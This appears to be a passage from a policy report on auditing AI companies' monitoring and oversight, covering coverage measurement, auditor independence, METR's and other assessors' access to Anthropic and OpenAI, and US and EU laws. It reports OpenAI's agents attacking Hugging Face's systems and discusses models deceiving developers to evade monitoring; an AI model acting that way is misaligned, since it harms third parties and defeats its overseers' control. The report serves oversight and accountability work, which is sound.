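| Systems | 196 | 300 | 65% | 34% |
| Sessions per month | 900,000 | 1,000,000 | 90% | 47% |
| High-risk systems | 27 | 60 | 45% | 24% |

All three rows could describe the same firm. It monitors the popular tools, so its coverage is high by volume but low for high-risk systems, perhaps because specialist teams set those up themselves. The last column assumes that the firm handles 52.5 per cent of cases correctly whichever systems they occur in, which the auditor could check by planting more cases in the high-risk ones.

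Measuring coverage by the number of sessions makes sense if each session carries a similar small risk, as when staff might paste a customer's details into any chatbot. Measuring it by risk is better for agents that can move money or change software, since a few sessions could cause most of the harm. But a firm that decides alone which systems are high-risk can improve its figure by reclassifying the ones it doesn't monitor as low-risk, so the auditor should make or at least review the classification.

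Both alternatives also require information about systems that nobody has found. Capture-recapture suggests that about 50 systems are in neither source, but it doesn't show how heavily staff use them or what they can do. Heavily used systems probably leave more traces, so the undiscovered ones may add little to the total volume, but an auditor can't assume that they also add little risk.

### Report the result with its limits

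An honest report to customers would put the firm's monitoring coverage at no more than 78 per cent, because the firm monitors 196 systems and independent records show that it has at least 250. The report would also include the best estimate, 65 per cent, and explain that this is probably too high because the two sources overlap. Finally, it would include the results of tests on monitored systems, in which the firm acted in time on 21 of 40 planted violations.

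The audit report should also include which records the auditor used, which ones the auditor requested but did not get, which parts of the firm were left out, who designed the test cases, and when the period covered by the audit ended. The end date matters more in AI audits than in most others because a firm might adopt a dozen new tools in the quarter after the audit, and readers could easily keep relying on the report after it is out of date.

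### Evidence inside an AI company

A company that builds AI models has much more to audit than a list of tools. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) suggests evidence for internal auditors to collect and a test for each item. The table gives some of its examples.

| Evidence | What the auditors would test |
|---|---|
| The company's safety framework | Whether it has ever stopped or changed a decision to develop or release a model |
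| Minutes of the board and its risk committee | Whether the company released a model despite unresolved safety concerns |
| Full reports of staged attacks on a model | Whether the company fixed the underlying causes or only blocked particular prompts |
| The model's weights, the numbers that training produces | Whether the version the company released is the one it tested for safety |
| Change logs for training code | Whether anyone made unauthorised or undocumented changes |
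| Logs of access, queries and security events | How attackers behaved when the company detected and blocked them, and how well its controls worked |
| Incident reports | Whether each incident led to suitable changes |

Gomez and colleagues sort audit evidence into four types. Structural information, such as policies and organisation charts, describes what the company intends. Procedural information describes how staff should carry that out. Operational information, such as interviews and incident records, shows what staff do in practice, and technical information includes logs and the models themselves. An auditor who sees only policies and procedures can find only flaws in their design. If the company withholds technical information, Gomez and colleagues think its auditors should offer only limited assurance and explain why.

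In one hypothetical audit finding, a company's routine deletion of old data removes the conversations around an incident before anyone can investigate it. Such deletion would also prevent auditors who arrive at the end of the quarter from tracing flagged cases, so they should ask the company at the start of the quarter to preserve its records.

Most of these tests begin with records that the company already keeps. Gomez and colleagues say that auditors with technical access could verify whether logging is complete, but none of their listed tests checks for AI activity missing from the logs. An audit of a coverage claim should start with that check. At an AI company, records of computing time are a promising independent source, because every request to a model uses computing time that someone has to account for. If the logged requests account for only 80 per cent of the computing time that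 models used, the auditors know roughly how much unlogged activity to look for. The match would be imprecise, since some requests use far more computing time than others, but a large gap would be hard to explain.

### Figures that AI companies could publish

Outsiders can't run these tests themselves, so they depend on what companies publish. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a report from a 2026 fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines monitoring that reviews agents' actions afterwards. It identifies only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had published anything about monitoring their internal agents this way. Both test their monitoring with invented transcripts in which an agent does something harmful.

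GovAI found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had published enough for outsiders to judge how well its monitoring works. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag the invented transcripts. But later filters can discard a flag before a person sees it, and Anthropic doesn't say how many transcripts reach human review. In the invented firm, the equivalent flag rate would be 32 of 40, or 80 per cent, although reviewers saw only 28. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged, but this is a weak test if employees notice only the obvious cases.

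The report asks companies to publish four figures, which the invented firm could calculate from its audit.

| Figure | Result for the invented firm |
|---|---|
| Share of model outputs that the company monitors, for each type of deployment | Not yet known; the audit measured 65% of systems and 90% of sessions |
| Share of invented attacks that reach human review | 28 of 40 (70%) |
| Share of those that reviewers escalate | 24 of 28 (86%) |
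| Time between an attack and its detection | The auditor would need to record when the firm detected each case |

Asking for separate coverage figures is sensible, as Anthropic's five rates showed, but the list of figures ends when a reviewer escalates a case. The invented firm acted on only 21 of its 24 escalated cases in time, so companies should also publish the share of escalated cases they act on before a deadline.

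GovAI adds that the invented attacks must resemble real ones, or the detection figures will mean little. This may be the hardest recommendation to follow, because the people who write the test cases tend to know what the monitor looks for, and there are few real examples of an AI agent sabotaging its developer to compare them with. A company could reduce the first problem by having outsiders write some of the cases and publishing the results for easy and difficult cases separately.

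## Who should do the audit, who should pay and what should they see?

A completeness test reveals little if the auditor would rather not find anything. Organisations usually choose and pay their own auditors, and an auditor who reports too many faults may lose the client. The best evidence on how much this conflict of interest matters comes from factories in western India.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

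The state of Gujarat requires factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. Traditionally each factory hired its own, who measured its emissions and reported them to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative on 473 plants over two years. They picked about half of the plants at random and changed four things for them:

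- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of measuring properly.
- A second team went back to some of the plants and repeated the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The traditional audits were almost useless. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the legal limit for airborne particles, but the figure was 59 per cent in the repeat readings. Many of the false readings were just under the limit.

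Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more honest about the plants assigned to them than about the plants that had hired them, so they evidently already knew how to measure pollution.

The plants with honest auditors also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The fall was modest but came mainly from the worst polluters, who probably had the most to fear from the regulator.

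Nobody can tell which change produced the result, because random assignment, central payment, the fixed fee and the rechecks all began together, and only the bonus for accuracy came later. The rechecks may have mattered a great deal, because an auditor with a guaranteed fee can still save a day's work by inventing a reading if nobody will repeat it. Copying only the central fund might not produce the same result.

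### Would it work for AI?

An AI version of the Gujarat scheme could pay auditors from a levy on companies, have someone other than the companies assign them, and send a second team to redo some of their work. But Gujarat had qualified auditors to choose from and a regulator that could punish plants. Few organisations can examine a leading AI developer, so choosing among them at random would achieve less.

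Gujarat's auditors also had something definite to measure. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature. Companies rarely make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control.

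Monitoring coverage is an exception. A claim such as "98 per cent of agent sessions reached the monitor last quarter" is nearly as easy to check as a dust reading, because a second team can draw a fresh sample from the same records and compare results. Coverage audits would therefore be a sensible place to try the Gujarat design first.

### Examiners by invitation

AI companies have so far chosen and invited their own examiners. In October, Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started to receive "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team's six researchers have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Sizov's report for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026). Anthropic compares the METR researchers to the resident inspectors that regulators place in large banks.

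OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised the same level of access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors with narrower tasks:

- Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people will spend four months on this.
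- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It has also provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring again.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training.

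The table compares the terms. Those for OpenAI come mainly from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which quotes the announcements at length. "Tokens" are the units in which AI companies sell use of their models.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the examiner? | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who pays? | METR takes no money from Anthropic but gets free tokens | METR takes no money from AI companies; OpenAI gives Apollo the tools and computing power for its tests |
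| What may the examiner see? | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | What each agreed assessment needs |
| Who may redact? | Anthropic, in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | OpenAI, for confidential information; it can't redact Apollo's findings just for being unfavourable |
| Who may publish? | METR, without a veto by Anthropic | The assessors, though Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

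Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is reasonable for a security hole, since publishing it early would help attackers. It is harder to justify for a coverage figure, because by the time the assessor publishes the figure, the company can truthfully say it is out of date.

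One of Apollo's terms, which could matter a lot for audits of oversight, is that it can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If an engineer mentions that monitoring was down for a week in August, Apollo would need to find the gap in the logs or get OpenAI to confirm it. Good auditors would look for the gap anyway, because a remark is weak evidence. But if the logs no longer exist, OpenAI can keep the finding out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo may then say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

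In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers say the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised. Mowshowitz agrees that it isn't the employee-level access Altman pledged, but welcomes it because the assessors are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to let them in. Mowshowitz is more doubtful about Goodfire, whose role looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down.

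When outside testing is voluntary, a company can refuse it. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing. By contrast, the plants in the Gujarat experiment couldn't replace their auditors.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR's first big study with close access shows what an invited examiner can learn and how little of it may reach the public. From August to October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed the company's internal data.

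METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. One measure it published, based on benchmark scores, gave 1.9 times, but other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. This is plausible, and it isn't only a commercial excuse, since Anthropic has said publicly that it wants the industry to slow down. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't check whether they would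 have interpreted it differently.

Anthropic could also redact more here than under the terms it announced in October. METR states that Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, not only information in a few fixed categories. The work began two months before the announcement, which may explain the difference. The next assessment should show whether the narrower terms apply in practice.

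METR could at least describe the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust. An ordinary redacted report might have left them thinking that the published benchmark scores were the main evidence.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons business and science committee, asked Anthropic for the full report in November. Anthropic refused on 4 December. In its reply to the committee, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), Anthropic accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne answered in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026) that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the material, but not a reason to withhold it from a committee that would treat it as confidential. He asked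 for a copy by 11 December.

Brundage and colleagues recommend something similar to Byrne's request. They suggest publishing a redacted version of an audit and giving the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Someone besides the auditor could then judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

Audits of monitoring coverage should need far fewer redactions. Knowing what share of agent sessions reached a monitor would barely help a competitor build a better model. An attacker could use a list of the systems the company doesn't monitor, but an auditor can publish the percentage without naming them.

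### Can a guest be independent?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those people. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside.

Gyges also points out that METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts tokens that may be worth millions of dollars. METR recently received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. According to Gyges, the money for that programme came from Coefficient Giving, a charitable funder whose main backers have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR but admits having no proof.

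Two of Gyges's objections would apply to any small nonprofit, regardless of its personal ties. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can also end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisors.

Money seems a smaller problem than access. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could probably afford to buy tokens, but it can't buy access to a company's internal records. Even without a fee, an organisation whose work depends on such access has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies that grant it, much as Gujarat's auditors wanted next year's contract.

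So far METR has not behaved much like Gujarat's hired auditors. It estimated that up to a quarter of a broad class of OpenAI's agent traffic was never meant to reach a monitor. In November it also published a second document on Anthropic, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in which it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An examiner trying to please the company would be unlikely to volunteer that. Still, nobody outside can check what METR chose not to pursue, and a company would also want a few awkward findings from an examiner that needs to look credible.

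The case for accepting these compromises is that outsiders who refuse them learn much less. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors, and so must show the evidence to a few people who then publish their conclusions. OpenAI's monitoring gaps support this argument, because nobody could have measured them without seeing the company's code and logs.

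Outsiders may learn little from a shorter visit on tighter terms. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. They had six days, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). They could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact anything non-public.

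METR's access is much better than the realistic alternatives in 2026, which were a visit like the one after the Hugging Face breach or no visit at all. Gyges is still right that METR is no substitute for a bank supervisor. The worst weakness of METR's access is that Anthropic can withdraw it, and METR can't fix that by being more scrupulous.

### Independent people, tools and evidence

The argument about METR mostly concerns people and money. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) add two other ways an audit of AI agents can lack independence. The auditor may use the same AI as the system under audit, and the audited company may control the evidence. They grade all three from 0 to 3. The table simplifies their grades for people and evidence.

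| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | Who could have tampered with the evidence unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The organisation reviews itself | Anyone, including the AI agent, because the evidence is the agent's own account |
| 1 | The auditor is a second team under the same managers | The company that keeps the logs, but not the agent |
| 2 | The auditor is a separate organisation that the audited company pays | Only someone who falsified the records before the system sealed them |
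| 3 | Somebody else appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable rights of access | Nobody, unless the secure hardware that made the records has failed |

The remaining grade measures how much technology the auditor and the audited system share, such as the underlying model, the tools and the filters. This matters because similar models tend to make similar mistakes. Suppose a company's monitor and the auditor's AI each miss 20 per cent of violations. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same 4 per cent of violations, so the auditor catches four fifths of what the monitor missed. If the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5, both miss the same 12 per cent and the auditor catches two fifths of what the monitor missed, and if they always fail together, it catches none of it.

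Adding more auditors with the same weakness doesn't help much. If any two of them have a correlation of ρ, then *n* of them are worth this many independent ones:

effective number of auditors = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation between auditors (ρ) is 0.5, a company will always have the equivalent of fewer than two independent auditors, however many it hires. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent votes.

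An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. METR's work at Anthropic would score poorly if it relied on logs that Anthropic controls, because such logs get a 1. METR also used most of its free tokens to analyse data, so it may have used Anthropic's own models to assess Anthropic. Repeating the important steps by hand would remove the reliance on those models, but not any reliance on Anthropic's logs.

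The lowest-grade rule seems too harsh because it gives a skilled outside team that relies on company logs the same grade as a second team under the same managers. Financial auditors also rely on clients' records, but they write to the client's bank to confirm the balance. An AI auditor could compare a company's logs with its cloud provider's bills.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate that a conventional internal audit of an agent would find only 5.9 per cent of the faults it could in principle detect. That figure comes from a mathematical model with assumed values, including a very high chance that two AI systems of the same family fail together. It illustrates the risk of shared AI models but does not measure how many faults real internal audits find.

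Ghanem and Al-Bander's most useful idea for coverage claims is that every important record should show whether the observation finished, what population it came from and what it excluded. They treat a record with no stated scope as evidence only about what it observed. This matters because a log can be impossible to forge and still leave out half of what happened. In one set of observations of 3,413 public web addresses, 82 had to be excluded because the software might have read only part of the page. For 74 of those, it had stopped exactly at its size limit. If a page was longer than that limit, even a perfectly secure record would cover only its beginning.

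### How much does an auditor need to see?

Auditors usually ask for more access than companies offer. Brundage and colleagues argue that the right amount depends on how much assurance readers need. They recommend the lowest of their four assurance levels as a minimum for all developers of the most capable models, and think the leading developers should soon reach the second. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which was long enough for the second level, but it studied one question rather than the company's practices as a whole.

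Some of the paper's many authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which now examine OpenAI. They clearly stand to gain from more audits and deeper access for auditors, but they also know better than most what a shallow audit misses.

Goyal and colleagues tested whether more access always helps. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how far each could see inside the audited model, how many queries it could make, and how large the auditing network was.

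| What the auditor had to do | What helped most |
|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people | More queries and a larger auditing network |
| Detect when a developer passes off a model's answer to one input as its answer to another | Seeing further inside the model |
| Detect when a language model is lying | A first look inside the model; seeing further added little |

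When the lies were of a kind the auditor had not trained on, access to more of the model's internals sometimes made the auditor perform worse, while a larger auditing network still helped. Companies and auditors may therefore be able to negotiate over access. A company that won't reveal a model's internals could allow more queries instead, at least for a fairness audit. But the experiments simulated audits, and the first two used small models built for the purpose, so their estimates of how much of one resource can replace another won't carry over to a real company.

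None of the tasks was an audit of monitoring coverage, which needs a different kind of access. The auditor needs payment records, computing bills and raw activity logs, but has little use for a model's internal layers. A company can therefore protect its most valuable secrets and still allow a thorough coverage audit. The logs contain private conversations, so the auditor may have to read the sample on the company's premises. This is inconvenient, but auditors already work this way at OpenAI.

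### What companies have promised

AI companies could commit to audits in their safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they will manage catastrophic risks, but few have promised much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent.

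Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero for involving internal auditors. The typical framework also scored zero for having an executive whose main job is managing risk. When frameworks describe important actions, such as pausing development, they often use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", which would give an auditor nothing definite to test.

A zero means only that the framework contained no such commitment. A large technology company may well employ internal auditors without mentioning them in a document about catastrophic risk. But a company can easily drop an unwritten practice, and outsiders can't hold the company to it. The scores also depend on the scorers' judgement, and companies may have revised their frameworks since 2025.

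Companies could score higher by adopting practices that other companies already use. A framework that combined the best score any company earned on each criterion would get 54 per cent, three times the median. For governance, which includes audit, it would get 75 per cent, compared with a median of 20 per cent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the gap is widest in governance because companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while methods for analysing AI risk are still being developed.

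### Who checks the auditors?

An independent auditor can still do bad work. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. It would have government-approved standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They would also require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor.

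Such a body would check AI auditors' work, roughly as the second team did in Gujarat. It would probably find many deficient audits, as PCAOB inspectors have in financial auditing. But it could check little if companies redacted the evidence first, so its inspectors would need at least the same access as the auditors.

Auditors also need checking because they increasingly use AI themselves. In June 2025 the Financial Reporting Council, the UK's audit regulator, published a review of how six of the largest audit firms approve automated tools, including AI, for use in audits. It found that the firms did not formally monitor how those tools affected audit quality.

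The tools may well improve audits, and the firms test them before approving them. But approval shows only that a tool worked at the time of the test, and a client with the same gap in its own controls could expect its auditor to criticise it. The firms could test their tools each year by planting known errors in a set of practice accounts and counting how many the tools find. Clients can't run that test, so the regulator would have to ask for the results.

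## Which laws require an outside check of AI oversight?

AI developers can still refuse most outside examiners, but legislators have begun to limit this. California and New York require developers to publish statements about how they manage risk, and penalise false ones. Illinois will also require an independent auditor's opinion, as the European Union already does for large online platforms. None of these laws requires a company to calculate what share of its AI it monitors. If a company publishes an accurate figure that covers too little of its AI, it breaks the law only if the figure violates a more general rule.

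### California and New York require a statement

The three state laws have much in common. DLA Piper (2026) suggests they may be turning into a national standard by default, because there is no federal law and companies' disclosures are public everywhere.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
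| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |

Their main requirements apply to "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a model contributes to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

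California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, on Public.law, lists ten topics for the framework, including the risks of using models inside the company and the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and regularly send state officials confidential summaries of the risks from internal use.

New York's wording is slightly stricter than California's. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each topic, according to New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), while California requires them only to describe how they "approach" it. New York has also set up an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill introduced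 in the New York State Assembly (2026) lets that office consider extra reporting requirements, so it could probably ask developers for coverage figures, with the population stated, without a new law.

Few failures of oversight count as critical safety incidents. Under New York's definition, losing control of a model counts only if somebody dies or is injured, or if the harm is catastrophic. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. A developer whose monitoring had been off for months would not have to report that fact alone. California's legislators also narrowed some categories to incidents that cause actual harm, according to a State Assembly analysis.

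State officials can act once an incident is public. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. KQED reports that the campaign involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. California's attorney general served a subpoena on OpenAI in September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that he sued in November, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack. But this investigation followed an attack that the victim had noticed, and an attorney general has nothing to investigate when an unmonitored system has not yet harmed anyone.

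### Can a true figure break the law?

California and New York both ban "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, how a developer manages it, and whether a large developer follows its framework. Because the ban covers misleading statements as well as false ones, a developer could break it with a correct figure, for example by saying it monitors 99 per cent of its agents' activity when it has counted only one coding tool.

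The state would first have to show that the statement concerned catastrophic risk or the framework, and that the omission was material. A claim about stopping staff from pasting customer records into chatbots would probably fall outside the law. The ban also exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Many companies that overrate their oversight could plausibly claim good faith. But a court might well find it unreasonable to publish a percentage without ever having looked for unlisted systems.

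The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue. The publicity from a lawsuit could easily cost a developer more than the penalty itself.

The bigger weakness is that no one is required to check the statements routinely. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify it. The report concludes that California needs stronger arrangements for evaluation and assessment. Its contributors know the system well, but some have an interest in it, because one has since moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI and a third to the California office that receives incident reports.

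### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The state's House passed it by 110 votes to none in May (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The first audits are due after 1 January 2028.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets each developer choose and pay its own auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have shown its competence, including experience of employing or hiring people with expertise in frontier model safety. No public body accredits or assigns auditors. This arrangement would score 2 out of 3 on the scale that Ghanem and Al-Bander use for who controls the auditor. Gujarat's factories also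 chose their own auditors, with poor results, and banning fees that depend on the findings removes only the most direct pressure on the auditor.

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but frontier AI safety has no settled equivalent of the PCAOB's standards. The main benchmark is the Act, which requires the developer to follow its own framework.

The law gives developers a reason to promise less in their frameworks. Suppose a developer monitors 99 per cent of its internal coding agents but none of its research agents. It has kept its promise if it committed only to monitoring internal coding agents, but the auditor would have to report a deviation if it had promised to monitor all internal use of frontier models.

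A determined auditor could rely on either of two provisions to compare a coverage claim with independent records. The report must include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, and controls that miss a whole class of agents are an obvious target for criticism. The audit also covers compliance with the ban on misleading statements, because that ban is in the same section of the Act. But nothing explicitly requires a completeness test, so a less determined auditor could accept the developer's inventory without checking it.

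The auditor may see unredacted documents and anything else reasonably necessary for the audit, though the developer can insist on review at its offices and restrict copying and note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Both offices can request access to the report, but the Act allows redactions there too. If the developer redacts the description of what the auditor examined, readers may be unable to tell how much of its AI the opinion covers. The developer must still describe and justify each kind of redaction as far as secrecy allows.

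A bill introduced in the New York State Senate (2026) in May would address several of these problems.

| | Illinois law | New York bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who may audit? | Any competent firm without a financial interest | The same at first, but only firms accredited by the state from 2029 |
| Does the auditor check the redactions? | The law does not specifically ask for it | Yes, in documents the developer publishes under the RAISE Act |
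| Does the auditor compare public statements with its findings? | Only through the general ban on misleading statements | Yes, explicitly |
| Can regulators see the full report? | No clear right to an unredacted copy | Yes, on request |

The third row matters most for coverage claims. An auditor who found unmonitored research agents would have to consider whether the developer's public statements were consistent with that finding, but the bill would still leave it to the auditor to look for such agents. New York still required no independent audit when Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compared the three states in July.

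### The EU AI Act checks one system at a time

The EU AI Act treats AI largely as a product. Before putting a "high-risk" system on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets requirements such as record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. Article 43 determines who carries out the assessment.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
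| AI for hiring, education, credit scoring and most other uses on the Act's list | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | The provider may do it if it has fully applied the official technical standards; otherwise an outside body must |
| AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices | Whoever the existing product law requires, often an outside body |

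In 2026 the EU postponed these requirements to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products.

Even the outside assessments would not catch an inflated coverage figure, because the assessor examines whether a particular system allows people to oversee it, not how many systems an organisation watches. Organisations that use high-risk systems will have to monitor them and keep their logs, but the Act does not make them hire an auditor to confirm that they do.

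Whether an outside check is required also depends on whether the provider classifies the system as high-risk. New York City's hiring law gives employers similar discretion. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found published bias audits for only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, and this discretion may be part of the reason.

### Yearly audits of large platforms

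Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a yearly independent audit of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Auditors check whether the companies meet their obligations under the Act, which include assessing and reducing the risks their services create. Many of the systems that recommend and remove posts use AI, so these audits cover part of the companies' oversight of AI.

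The platform chooses and pays the auditor, but the law excludes firms that have recently sold the platform related services and limits how long it can keep the same auditor. Auditors must reach reasonable assurance and give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is positive, the platform has a month to set out how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or why it won't.

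The first audit reports came out in late 2024. Auditors generally found that platforms met most of their obligations but fell short on some, so the audits were more than a formality. Critics say the law leaves important terms vague and that platforms supplied many of the definitions and benchmarks themselves, as Meta had for the figures EY checked.

Such an audit might not catch a figure like Facebook's old 97 per cent, which ignored the posts its software missed. Platforms must publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is, and an auditor who looked only at those could approve such a figure. One who examined whether the platform had properly assessed the risk from hate speech should ask about the missed posts. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that even a very independent audit, if badly designed, produces "only well-attested irrelevance". The law does at least stop a company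 from quietly leaving out a service, because the European Commission decides which services it covers.

### Defence contractors used to score themselves

US defence contracting offers a precedent for replacing self-assessment with outside checks. Contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified defence information must meet 110 cybersecurity requirements. From late 2020 they had to assess themselves and enter their score in a government database. A contractor that met every requirement scored 110, and the lowest possible score was −203.

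Officials already had reason to doubt contractors' assurances, because in 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general had found that contractors did not consistently use required safeguards such as strong passwords and multifactor authentication. Some of the scores they reported were also badly wrong. MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In 2022 a consultant it had hired put the score at −142, a difference of 246 points on a 313-point scale. The company did not correct the database until June 2023, after the government had subpoenaed it, and it paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle the case.

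The Justice Department alleged that the Georgia Institute of Technology's score of 98 was for a campus-wide computer system that did not exist, and applied to none of the systems that would hold defence information. Georgia Tech disputed the allegations, and its research corporation settled for $875,000 in 2025. If the government was right, checking the arithmetic would not have exposed the problem, because the score did not cover the relevant systems.

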